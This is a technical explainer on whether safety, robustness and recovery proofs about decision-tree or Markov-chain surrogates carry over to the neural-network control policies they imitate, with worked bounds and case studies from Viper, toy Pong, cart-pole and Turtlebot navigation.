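The constants can also be hard to bound. If a robot moves by just a millimetre, its laser beam can slip past the edge of a box, and the reading can jump from 30 centimetres to a metre. A policy that reacts to this reading then has a very large $L_\pi$ as a function of position. A decision tree's output also jumps at the boundaries between its leaves, but this does not matter here because the derivation uses only the original policy's sensitivity. The derivation also requires a $\delta$ that holds in every state either run might reach, which no finite number of test runs can establish.

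### Agreement in most visited states

The Turtlebot has only three actions, and turning left is not close to going forward, so the analyst can instead count how often the two policies choose the same action. Suppose the original policy runs for $H$ steps and the surrogate agrees with it in a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of the states the original visits, averaged over runs.

Suppose both policies start in the same state and face the same random events, such as sensor noise. Probability theorists call this a *coupling*. As long as the policies agree, they take the same action and reach the same next state, so the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. If one robot crashes within $H$ steps and the other does not, the policies must have disagreed in at least one of the $H$ states that the original policy visited.

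Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that they disagree in the state the original visits at step $t$. The probability of at least one disagreement is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_H$, which equals $H\varepsilon$ because $\varepsilon$ is the average of these numbers. For any event $E$ that depends only on the first $H$ steps,

$$\left|P_{\text{original}}(E) - P_{\text{surrogate}}(E)\right| \le H\varepsilon.$$

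The event can be a crash, arrival at the goal by a deadline, or recovery within a given number of steps.

The bound is useful only when fidelity is very high. To keep the error within one percentage point over 200 steps, $\varepsilon$ must be at most $0.01/200 = 0.00005$, or one disagreement in 20,000 states. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* states the same bound for a tree with 97.9% fidelity. Over 200 steps, that bound allows a difference of 4.2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

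Showing with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most 0.00005 takes about 60,000 independent samples without a single disagreement. If the true rate were higher, the probability that $n$ independent samples all agree would be less than $(1 - 0.00005)^n$, which falls below 5% at about $n = 60{,}000$. Successive states of one run are not independent, so the samples would have to come from separate runs.

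Counting whole runs takes less work, since the argument only needs disagreements to occur in at most 1% of them. Finding no disagreement in 299 independent runs supports that claim at the same confidence. These runs contain 59,800 states, so the number of comparisons is about the same. But 299 crash-free runs of the original policy would be enough to show, at the same confidence and without a surrogate, that it crashes in at most 1% of runs. Comparing the policies is worthwhile mainly when an engineer wants to check many properties, because the same 299 runs cover every event over 200 steps.

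The analyst should measure $\varepsilon$ on states from the original policy's runs, in the proportions in which they occur, because the first disagreement always happens in a state the original has reached. A sample spread evenly over the arena can mislead, because the tree might agree with the network in 99.99% of the arena but disagree in a narrow doorway that every run passes through. Almost every run would then contain a disagreement. Viper's training data is also unsuitable, since it includes states reached by earlier trees and gives critical states extra weight. By symmetry, the derivation would also work with states from the final surrogate's runs, but not with an arbitrary mixture of the two.

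The bound does not limit what happens after the first disagreement. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) cites a result by Ross and Bagnell that an imitator that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on an expert's states can make up to $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps, because one mistake may take it to unfamiliar states where it keeps making more. The same quadratic factor appears when an engineer measures resilience as the number of steps spent near obstacles. The runs separate with probability up to $H\varepsilon$ and can then differ by up to $H$ steps, so the averages can differ by up to $H^2\varepsilon$, which is two steps at $H = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.00005$.

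### Limits on disagreement in every state

When policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, an analyst can limit the chance of disagreement in each state, not only on average. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) calls two policies $\alpha$-coupled if their random choices can be linked so that, in every state, they choose different actions with probability at most $\alpha$. The paper's example is two policies that use the same random seed to draw their actions.

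The probability of no disagreement over $k$ steps is then at least $(1-\alpha)^k$, so the probability of any event over those steps differs by at most $1 - (1-\alpha)^k$. Spork and colleagues give the same formula for *$\varepsilon$-bisimilar* Markov chains, whose states match up to an error of $\varepsilon$ in their transition probabilities. They credit it to Bian and Abate, who prove it in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017). The bound is still useless with an error of 0.021 in every state, because it reaches 98.6 percentage points after 200 steps.

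A limit in every state helps with nested properties, such as "with probability at least 99%, the robot stays in states from which it has at least a 95% chance of recovering within five steps". This is not a single event over $H$ steps, because it depends on the chance of recovery from each state the robot reaches. If that chance is 95.0% on the surrogate and 94.9% on the original, the inner condition is true on the surrogate but false on the original. Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino (2021), in *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL*, address this by slightly loosening every threshold in the formula. They prove that approximately bisimilar states then satisfy the same PCTL formulas, with an extra error that grows in proportion to the number of steps considered.

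Without a time limit, even a tiny error per step can greatly change the probability that an event eventually happens. If one robot crashes with probability 0.001 at each step and another never crashes, their chains are 0.001-bisimilar, but the first robot is certain to crash eventually. Spork and colleagues give an example of three states that are pairwise $\varepsilon$-bisimilar for any positive $\varepsilon$, although their probabilities of eventually reaching a goal are 0, 1/2 and 1.

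They also describe a condition that avoids this. If both chains label exactly the states from which the goal is unreachable, their probabilities of eventually reaching the goal differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the average number of steps until the agent reaches either the goal or a labeled state. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and an average of 50 steps, the difference is at most five percentage points. But an engineer would need to know from which states the network can never succeed, which is much of what checking task completion is meant to establish.

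These errors can add up when one surrogate is used to approximate another. If a chain's behaviour is within 0.01 of a decision tree's, and the tree's is within 0.01 of the network's, the chain's may differ from the network's by as much as 0.02. Spork and colleagues give an example of a row of states in which each is $1/n$-bisimilar to the next, but the first and last, $n$ steps apart, behave completely differently.

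### Why robustness needs more

Local robustness concerns all readings near a given one, and many of these never occur in an ordinary run. For example, sensor noise can produce a combination of seven laser distances that no arrangement of walls would produce. A tree and a network may agree on every reading either has received and still disagree on such a combination. Even if their closed loops are bisimilar, the network may not be robust where the tree is if the model does not include noise, because bisimulation compares only what can happen from the starting state.

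For a single given reading, local robustness is still an ordinary safety property, as Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, point out. Once the analyst knows the network's action for the original reading, one evaluation on a noisy reading can refute it. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) contrasts this with *global robustness*, which requires the same of every reading:

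$$\forall x, x': \quad \lVert x - x' \rVert \le r \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(x) = \pi(x').$$

A counterexample is now a pair of readings less than $r$ apart that lead to different actions. Neither reading violates the property alone, so global robustness is a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *2-safety* if any violation can be shown with two finite runs. They prove that checking such a property is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on two copies of the system side by side. For a network with 32 hidden neurons, this means verifying a combined network with 64.

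Taken literally, global robustness rules out every useful policy, because any policy that changes its action somewhere along a continuous range of readings gives different actions for two almost identical readings. For example, the one-neuron network from the previous section switches from turning to going forward at a distance of 1.5, so it gives different actions for 1.499 and 1.501. Athavale and colleagues therefore require the same action for two nearby inputs only if the network's confidence is high for at least one of them. Confidence here is the highest probability the network assigns to any of its options.

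Robustness can transfer if the relation between surrogate and original holds for every possible input. Clarkson and Schneider prove that removing runs never breaks a safety hyperproperty. So if the surrogate allows only "turn left" throughout a region, and the network always chooses an action that the surrogate allows, the network also turns left throughout that region. For continuous actions, suppose the original's action is always within $\delta$ of the surrogate's. If the surrogate's actions on two nearby readings differ by at most $\eta$, the original's then differ by at most $\eta + 2\delta$. High fidelity on visited states is not enough, however high it is, because the bound $H\varepsilon$ does not cover readings that the original never receives.

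### Which properties transfer

The table assumes that the analyst has established the relation for the policy and the environment in which it will operate.

| Relation | Safety | Task completion | Recovery and resilience | Local robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimilar closed loops | Transfers, including exact probabilities | Transfers, including exact probabilities | Both transfer if the labels record the level of risk | Transfers only if the model includes noisy readings |
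| Surrogate allows everything the original does | "No run crashes" transfers | "Every run arrives" transfers; "some run arrives" does not | "Every run recovers in time" transfers; averages transfer only as worst cases | Transfers if the relation holds for every input |
| Actions differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere | Transfers while the safety margin exceeds the drift | Arrival by a deadline transfers with the same margin | Recovery by a deadline transfers with the same margin; measures of distance shift by up to the drift | Transfers with an extra allowance of $2\delta$ |
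| Same action in a share $1-\varepsilon$ of visited states | Crash probability over $H$ steps changes by at most $H\varepsilon$ | Probability of arrival within $H$ steps changes by at most $H\varepsilon$ | Probability of recovery within $H$ steps changes by at most $H\varepsilon$; average time at risk by at most $H^2\varepsilon$ | Does not transfer |

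## Do proofs on a decision tree hold for the network it imitates?

Proofs on a decision tree do not, in general, hold for the network it imitates. Engineers can usually establish only that the tree and the network agree in most visited states, which is too weak to extend most of the proofs below to the network.

The approach goes back to Viper, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* to obtain decision-tree policies that are easy to verify. They wanted to run the tree in place of the network, so their proofs apply to the policy in use. An engineer who verifies the tree but deploys the network has to work out what each proof implies for the network.

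### How Viper builds a tree

A tree fitted only to recordings of the network's runs has nothing to guide it after its first mistake. Viper therefore also collects states that its trees reach:

1. Run the network for several episodes and store each state with the network's action.
2. Draw a training sample from the stored states, favouring those in which a wrong action would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
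4. Run the new tree, store every state it reaches with the action the network would choose there, and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, Viper keeps the tree that scores best in cross-validation, a test on data held back from the fitting.

Most of this comes from DAgger, the imitation method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Viper adds the weighting in step 2. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the network from then on, and let $V(s)$ be the same quantity for the network's own action. The weight of a state is

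$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the reward that the worst possible action would cost. Suppose the Turtlebot is in the open, where its best action is worth 2.00 and its worst 1.98. The weight is 0.02. If it is about to hit a box, the best action might be worth 1.5 and the worst −1, which gives a weight of 2.5. Viper then draws the second state 125 times as often as the first.

The weighting keeps trees small, because they need few nodes for decisions that hardly affect the reward. To play the Atari game Pong perfectly, Viper needed a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger, which lacks the weighting, needed 7,967.

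Viper's weighting has a drawback for verification: it allows the tree to disagree more with the network on decisions where a mistake loses little reward, and a property may depend on those decisions. Policy gradient methods train networks that produce action probabilities but no $Q$, so Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of each action's probability. The weight then depends on how much more probable one action is than another under the network's policy, which may not match how much reward a mistake would lose.

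### A guarantee about average reward

Bastani and colleagues prove a guarantee for Q-DAgger, the general method on which they base Viper. Let $G(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy over $T$ steps, $\pi^*$ the network and $\hat\pi$ the best of the imitators from all rounds. With high probability,

$$G(\hat\pi) \ge G(\pi^*) - T\varepsilon_N - \tilde O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the best-fitting policy's average weighted error over all the states collected in $N$ rounds. The last term does not grow with $T$, apart from logarithmic factors. DAgger's bound has an additional factor that can be as large as $T$ in tasks where one mistake loses all later reward. Weighting states by how much reward a mistake there could lose removes that factor, provided the imitator is accurate in the critical states.

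The guarantee does not quite apply to Viper. The proof assumes an error measure that is convex in the imitator's parameters, which means roughly that small improvements always lead towards the best fit. Decision trees do not meet this condition, so Bastani and colleagues describe their tree version as a heuristic. The theorem also requires a number of rounds that grows with $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps. If a mistake can lose one unit of reward, 200 steps would require at least tens of thousands of rounds, ignoring constants. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds for Atari Pong.

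Even where the guarantee applies, it limits the loss of average reward, not the probability of a rare failure. The Turtlebot's reward falls by 0.001 for each step and by 2 if the robot crashes instead of arriving. Suppose the network never crashes, and a tree takes two fewer steps in every run but crashes just before the goal in one run in a thousand. The tree gains an average of 0.002 from the shorter runs and loses 0.002 from the crashes, so its average reward equals the network's. Similarly, a slower tree that never crashes can earn the same average reward as a network that crashes once in a thousand runs, and a proof that the tree never crashes would then be false of the network.

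Bastani and colleagues give an example in which fidelity is no better than reward for choosing a surrogate. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with a large reward below the second-to-last cell on the left and a slightly smaller one at the right-hand end. The network walks left and turns down at the correct cell. A policy that always walks left agrees with the network in every cell it visits except that one, where it walks past the turning and earns nothing. Choosing by fidelity would select this policy over one that always walks right, which disagrees with the network in every cell except the last but earns almost as much. Choosing by reward would select the policy that walks right, but any property proved about where it goes might not hold for the network.

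### Safety in toy Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues verified safety on a simplified version of Pong. A ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom to keep the ball in play. The state is five numbers, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. They trained a network that scored the maximum of 250 in 50 test games, and Viper extracted a tree of 31 nodes that also played perfectly.

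The property to prove is that the player never loses, however long the game lasts. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half should return there within 40 steps. If it does so from every possible start, the same argument applies from the new position, and the game never ends. Within each region of the state space, the tree and the ball's movement both follow linear rules, so 40 steps can be written as a long formula of linear inequalities. The constraint solver Z3 can then search this formula for a losing game.

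Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree moves the paddle back and forth and may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues repaired this in two separate ways, by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the faulty region and by making the paddle one unit longer. After either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

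None of these verdicts transferred to the network. The losing game was a false alarm, since Bastani and colleagues report that the network did not lose it. But they had "no way of knowing" whether the network lost others. The proof for the repaired tree does not settle that question, because the first repair changed only the tree and the second changed the game. By themselves, the network's 50 perfect test games show with 95% confidence only that it loses fewer than about 6% of games.

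Measuring fidelity would not have made the proof hold for the network. Over 40 steps, the bound $H\varepsilon$ from the previous section keeps the difference in losing probability below one percentage point only if the policies disagree in at most one visited state in 4,000. Even then, a proof that the tree never loses would show only that the network loses within 40 steps in fewer than 1% of games, and each further 40 steps would add to that risk.

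The safety proof for cart-pole, in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, applies even less to the network. A network with one hidden layer pushed the cart left or right and never dropped the pole in 100 test runs. A tree with a single yes-or-no test did equally well. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten of the 200 steps in a perfect run, and only when the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed all start within 0.05 of zero. The proof also replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

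Direct verification has since gone further than this result. CORA's pole-balancing proof covers 500 decisions of an actual network, so an engineer no longer needs the tree to get a ten-step proof for a network this small.

### Stability and the change of teacher

Bastani and colleagues also tried to verify stability for a network that balances the pole in place and for the tree they extracted from it, but neither was stable. The reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height, so a policy could sway forever and still score 200 out of 200.

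They therefore replaced the teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), a controller that computes its actions from a model of the physics. iLQR has its own stability guarantee near the upright position. From it they extracted a three-node tree whose leaves contain linear formulas for the force instead of fixed actions.

To prove this tree stable, they looked for a Lyapunov function. Within the leaf that contains the upright position, the tree is a linear controller, so standard optimisation tools can find such a function. The search took 3.9 seconds and proved stability at least for all states in which each of the four numbers is within 0.03 of zero. As in the safety proof, the equations of motion were approximated, here by a more accurate polynomial of degree five. An alternative method, which checks small pieces of the state space one by one, ran for over ten minutes and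 covered a region smaller by a factor of $10^{15}$.

The proof is therefore about a linear controller derived from another controller, and no neural network was involved. The only trained network in the experiment lacked the property.

A network can also be stable when the tree that imitates it is not. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a network held a pole almost still. A tree with up to seven levels of tests got the same score, keeping the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs, but the pole kept swinging between two angles. The paper is a student project, and it reports a swing of about 0.5 radians, which conflicts with its own rule that a run fails beyond 0.21 radians.

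The swinging is expected from a tree with a fixed force in each leaf. Near upright, the tree applies the same force whether the pole leans slightly left or slightly right, and it corrects the lean only when the pole has tilted far enough to reach another leaf. A finer tree makes the swing smaller but does not remove it. If an engineer used such a tree to check a smooth network for stability, the tree would fail the check even if the network were stable, which is why Bastani and colleagues needed linear formulas in the leaves.

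### Robustness in Atari Pong

The natural measure of local robustness is the *robustness radius*, the largest amount by which every reading can be off without changing the policy's action. It is easy to compute for a tree because each leaf covers a box of readings. The analyst can measure the distance from the current readings to every leaf with a different action and take the smallest.

Suppose one leaf of a Turtlebot tree outputs "turn left" when the reading ahead is below 0.30 metres and the reading to the right is above 0.50 metres. The robot is currently going forward, with readings of 0.45 metres ahead and 0.40 metres to the right. To reach that leaf, the first reading must fall by 0.15 metres and the second must rise by 0.10 metres. Both can change at once, so the distance to the leaf is the larger change, 0.15 metres. Finding the smallest change that alters the robot's action takes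 time proportional to the size of the tree, whereas the same problem is NP-hard for a network.

Bastani and colleagues computed the radius of their 769-node Pong tree at five random states. The results ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each computation took under 2.9 seconds. They also ran the solver Reluplex on a network at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of them and did not finish the fifth within an hour. It also located the radius only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

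These times do not show that the tree is a good stand-in for the network it imitates, because Reluplex checked a different one. The tree imitates a deep Q-network that plays from screen images. The network Reluplex checked was trained with policy gradients on the same seven numbers that the tree receives, such as the ball's position and velocity. Bastani and colleagues compared run times but not radii. They could not have compared the tree's radius directly with that of the deep Q-network, because an error of 0.5 in the ball's position does not correspond to any fixed amount of noise in the pixels.

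The run times are also hard to interpret. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object to drawing conclusions from comparisons like this one, because the software for trees is very different from the software for networks. They measured verification times only for networks. These times rose steeply with network size, so a tree's advantage depends on which network it replaces. Verifiers have also become much faster since 2018, as results for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks show.

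### How a small disagreement changes the radius

A tree's radius can be wrong for the network even when the two agree almost everywhere. In a simple example, a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the test readings are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The tree brakes below 1.0. The network does too, but a quirk in its training makes it also brake between 1.30 and 1.31. The two policies disagree on 0.01 of a range of 2, so fidelity is 99.5%.

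At a reading of 1.5, neither policy brakes. The tree first changes its action at 1.0, so its radius is 0.5. The network changes its action at 1.31, so its radius is 0.19. If the sensor can be off by 0.3, an analyst can prove that the error won't change the tree's action at 1.5, but it can change the network's.

The wrong verdicts are also much more common than the disagreements. With an error of up to 0.3, the tree is robust at every reading above 1.30, but the network is not robust anywhere between 1.30 and 1.61, because the error can cross an edge of the narrow band from any of these readings. The verdict is therefore wrong on 0.31 of a range of 2, or 15.5% of the test readings, while the policies disagree on 0.5%.

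No level of fidelity below 100% guarantees a minimum radius for the network. If the band ran only from 1.30 to 1.30001, fidelity would be 99.9995%, but the network's radius at 1.5 would still be about 0.20.

With more sensors, testing becomes even less likely to reveal the problem. Suppose there are seven such readings and the network disagrees with the tree only inside a cube with sides of 0.01. A random test point lands in that cube about once in $10^{16}$ attempts. But an error of up to 0.3 in each reading can move a point into it from anywhere in a cube with sides of 0.61, which contains about one point in 4,000. A fleet of cars would regularly encounter points in this larger cube, even though no realistic test set would include one from the smaller cube.

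A tree's radius can still suggest where to test the network. The tree switches to braking just below 1.0, so the analyst can evaluate the network at 0.99. If the network brakes there too, its radius at 1.5 is at most 0.51. But to assure robustness, the analyst needs a lower limit on the radius, which requires checking the network at every reading within that distance of 1.5. This is direct verification of a single decision, the task existing tools do best. Local robustness is therefore the easiest property to analyse on a tree, but also the one for which a tree is least needed when the network is small or medium-sized.

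*STACHE* (2025) defines a related notion, the *robustness region*. A policy's robustness region around a state contains all the states that can be reached from it through a chain of neighbouring states without a change of action. In the example, the network's region around 1.5 begins just above 1.31. Readings between 1.0 and 1.30 lead to the same action, but they are outside the region because the band separates them from 1.5. The definition deliberately includes hypothetical states that the agent could never reach by acting in its environment. Fidelity scores usually leave such states out. For instance, the 97.9% for the trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* is an average over 20,000 held-out state-action pairs.

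### Agreement away from the training states

Several recent studies have measured how surrogates behave under unfamiliar conditions, though most did not use decision trees. In *xSRL* (2024), the surrogate is a graph that summarises an agent's behaviour, and fidelity is the share of the agent's actions it predicts correctly. When an attacker disturbed one of the agents, fidelity dropped to 42.8%. *xSRL* attributes the drop to the agent behaving less consistently under attack. The cause makes little difference for verification, because a robustness claim is about exactly these conditions.

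*Faithful to What?* (2025) gives a cleaner measurement, but for a model of house prices rather than a policy. The network and its linear surrogate were trained on districts in the middle 80% of incomes. In the richest tenth, which was outside the training data, the surrogate still followed the network closely. In the poorest tenth, also outside the training data, its fidelity score fell to 0.289 because the network's output there was far from linear. The score on data from the middle 80% could not be used to predict which tail would have low fidelity.

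Two studies changed the physics instead of the inputs. In both, a neural network imitated a predictive controller, which plans ahead with a model of the system. *Coupled State-Space Modelling, Control, and Policy Distillation for Hybrid Rigid-Pneumatic Manipulators* (2026) tested a robot arm whose mass differed from the model. On the easier of two set-ups, the imitator degraded about as much as its teacher. On the harder one, both got much worse and the imitator fell 18 points below its teacher. In *Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC for Flying-Capacitor Three-Level Boost Converters* (2026), several imitators of the same controller performed alike under normal conditions, so a comparison there could not distinguish them. Once the electrical parameters shifted, the imitators trained on randomly varied parameters held up best.

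The remedy in all such cases is to train the surrogate on a wider range of states. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from networks with continuous actions. It groups the states the network visits, adds random noise to the centre of each group and records the network's action at the noisy state. This makes the rules more accurate near normal runs, where local robustness matters. But the noisy states are still only a sample, so they can miss a narrow band like the one at 1.30. *ORCAID* also reports that, across nine control tasks, a closer match to the network's actions did not always bring a higher reward, since small deviations add up over a run.

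A surrogate may even behave better than the network in unfamiliar states, so verifying it could make the network seem safer than it is. Researchers have often reported that policies written as short programs cope better with new situations than networks do. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and Zilles (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined four papers with this finding. Networks did as well as the programs after simple changes, such as a smaller architecture, the same few inputs that the programs received, or a reward that encouraged caution. But when an engineer verifies a program in place of an existing network, that network has had none of these changes and often takes more inputs than the program, so the gap may remain.

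### Equal or better scores from different policies

The Viper paper's abstract stresses that each tree performs as well as the original network. Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 small policies and found that they almost always matched the expert on simple, classic problems such as cart-pole, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. One reason is limited size. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) notes that a small tree imitating a complex policy can perform poorly because it uses its few nodes ineffectively.

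A decision tree sometimes outperforms the network it imitates. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes trees with up to 1,024 leaves that mostly matched their networks' rewards. The trees earned much less on two running-robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, but clearly more on LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a decision tree also outperformed its network. This is useful if the tree itself will be deployed, but it is a warning sign if the tree is a surrogate, because a tree can outperform its network only by acting differently in situations that affect the reward.

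*Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018) distinguishes fidelity from performance and notes that perfect fidelity implies equal performance. Nearly perfect scores on recorded data do not guarantee similar performance. Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, describes a robot-arm policy compressed from 12 layers to 8. On recorded data, the smaller network reached 0.996 and 1.000 of its 12-layer teacher's level on two standard measures. In simulation, the teacher put an aubergine into a basket in 40 of 72 attempts and the smaller network in none. In 24 attempts examined more closely, the smaller network moved the aubergine 18 times and grasped it 11 times, but never brought it to the basket.

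More training on recorded data did not help. The smaller network recovered when Jia replaced half of its training data with runs of the teacher in the environment where both would operate. It then succeeded in 18 of 36 new attempts, and the teacher in 17. Jia presents this as a single case, and the imitator was a network, not a tree. The error was also on the cautious side, since verifying the smaller network would have revealed a failure that the teacher does not have.

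*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) describes an experiment in which a claim was true of the surrogate but false of the original, which is the dangerous kind of error. A network learned to prevent blackouts in a simulated power grid by switching connections, with 219 possible actions. A decision tree with 100 leaves chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. Over 100 new scenarios, the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59, and the network did so in only 37. The claim that the grid survives three weeks in at least half of the scenarios therefore held for the tree but not for the network.

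Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons. The network chooses its actions at random according to learned probabilities, and sometimes picks a poor one. The tree always makes the same choice in the same state, so it leaves out the randomness of the network that would run the grid. It also learned only from states in which at least one line was above 85% of its capacity.

They also measured how much each policy depends on each input by shuffling that input's values and observing the effect. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mainly on which components were connected to which part of a substation. Such measurements are less reliable when inputs are correlated, as they are in a power grid. But if they are roughly right, a faulty load sensor could change the network's action without changing the tree's. An engineer who tested the tree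 for robustness to errors in the load readings would then find few problems, even though the network relies most on those readings.

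## Can resilience and recovery be checked on a Markov chain built from test runs?

An engineer can calculate resilience and recovery on a Markov chain built from test runs, after small changes to the published definitions. But the values can be wrong for the robot even when the chain's crash probability is exactly right, because the chain merges situations that are equally close to an obstacle, even if some lead back to safety and others lead to a crash.

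A Markov chain built from test runs summarises how the policy and the environment interacted, so unlike a decision tree, it needs no separate model of the environment.

### How the chain is built

Dong and colleagues trained a network to drive a Turtlebot3 Waffle Pi, a robot whose laser scanner looks in all directions and measures distances up to 3.15 metres. The network outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. It learned in a simulated maze, and the researchers also set up a laboratory with fixed and moving obstacles. They built the chain in five steps:

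1. Run the trained policy many times, adding random noise of a chosen strength to the laser readings.
2. Replace each moment of each run with a risk level. For example, more than three metres from the nearest obstacle is negligible risk, two to three metres is level 1 and one to two metres is level 2. The experiments used three such levels between negligible risk and a crash.
3. Count how often the robot moves from each level to each other level. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from level $i$ to level $j$, the estimated probability of that move is $n_{ij}/\sum_k n_{ik}$.
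4. Add a second chain with two states, "in progress" and "ended". At each step the mission ends with probability $1/l$, where $l$ is the average length of a mission in the test data.
5. Run both chains together in PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, and ask it for probabilities and averages.

The second chain has a random time limit and no goal, so a mission counts as complete if time runs out before the robot crashes. Even the vehicle that circles forever would get a perfect safety score if it circled in open space.

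The clock can also distort the crash probability. Suppose every test run lasts 100 steps, half of the runs end in a crash, and the robot stays at one risk level until the run ends. The chain's crash probability is then one per 200 steps, or 0.005 per step, while the clock runs out with probability 0.01 per step. Because the clock is twice as likely to run out as the robot is to crash, the chain gives a safety probability of about 67%, when the true figure is 50%. The error almost vanishes when crashes are rare, but it matters in experiments that add noise until the robot fails often.

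An analyst can avoid this by counting "finish" as a transition like any other. The chain's crash probability then equals the share of test runs that crashed, however the analyst chooses the risk levels. The example below uses this simpler design.

### The five definitions

In the table, "done" means the mission has ended without a crash. "Crit" and "low" apply only while the mission is in progress. "Crit" means the robot is at the highest risk level short of a crash, and "low" means it is at negligible risk. The symbol $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $P$ is a probability. $R_{\text{step}}$ is the average number of steps until an event. $R_{\text{dev}}$ is the average total deviation until that event, where each step adds a number $d_i$ that depends on the risk level.

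| Property | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The chance that the mission ends without a crash | $P(\Diamond\,\text{done})$ |
| Resilience | How little a successful mission deviates from negligible risk, relative to the worst possible deviation | $1 - \dfrac{R_{\text{dev}}(\Diamond\,\text{done})}{d_{\max}\,R_{\text{step}}(\Diamond\,\text{done})}$ |
| Robustness | The share of missions with a critical situation that still end without a crash | $\dfrac{P(\Diamond(\text{crit} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{done}))}{P(\Diamond\,\text{crit})}$ |
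| Detection | How early in the mission the robot first becomes critical | $1 - \dfrac{R_{\text{step}}(\Diamond\,\text{crit})}{R_{\text{step}}(\Diamond\,\text{done})}$ |
| Recovery | The number of steps from the first critical situation back to negligible risk | $R_{\text{step}}(\Diamond(\text{crit} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{low})) - R_{\text{step}}(\Diamond\,\text{crit})$ |

The robustness formula measures whether a robot escapes or crashes once it becomes critical, not its local robustness, although Dong and colleagues introduce the property in similar words. The robot scores 1 if it always escapes and 0 if it always crashes, whether it changes course at every small fluctuation in its sensor readings or ignores all noise.

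The detection score is also easy to misread, because its formula doesn't involve a detector. The score is highest when the robot enters a critical situation immediately, on the reasoning that a disturbance is then noticed sooner. A cautious robot that takes a long time to enter one therefore scores worse.

### A small example

An example chain has two risk levels, low and critical. At each step from low risk, the robot finishes with probability 0.05, moves to critical risk with probability 0.10 and otherwise stays at low risk. From critical risk, it returns to low risk with probability 0.6, stays at critical risk with probability 0.3 and crashes with probability 0.1.

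Let $s_L$ and $s_C$ be the chances of finishing without a crash from low risk and from critical. Then

$$s_L = 0.05 + 0.10\,s_C + 0.85\,s_L, \qquad s_C = 0.6\,s_L + 0.3\,s_C.$$

The second equation gives $s_C = \tfrac{6}{7}s_L$. Substituting this into the first gives $s_L = 7/9$ and $s_C = 2/3$. A mission starts at low risk, so safety is 0.78.

Robustness is 0.67, the same as $s_C$, because the next move in a Markov chain depends only on the current state. Once the robot is in the critical state, its chance of finishing is the same regardless of how it got there or how often it has been there before.

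### Averages that come out infinite

The resilience formula in the table does not give a usable number for this chain. Dong and colleagues define the total for a run that never reaches its target as infinite. In the example, 22% of runs crash and never reach "done", so the average over all runs is infinite. The same happens in any chain where a run can crash and cannot recover.

PRISM follows the same convention. According to its manual page *Reward-based properties*, the result is infinite whenever the chance of reaching the target is below 1. PRISM's FAQ describes this as a design choice that often makes sense, for instance when the total is time and the run goes on forever. The convention suits deviation less well, because a crashed robot in Dong and colleagues' chain adds no further deviation.

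They nevertheless report finite values for resilience, so either their calculation differed from the printed formula or a crash was not final in their model. The first explanation seems more likely, because they describe resilience as the deviation in a *successful* mission and say that the resilience of a crashed mission has no practical meaning, which would mean averaging over successful runs only.

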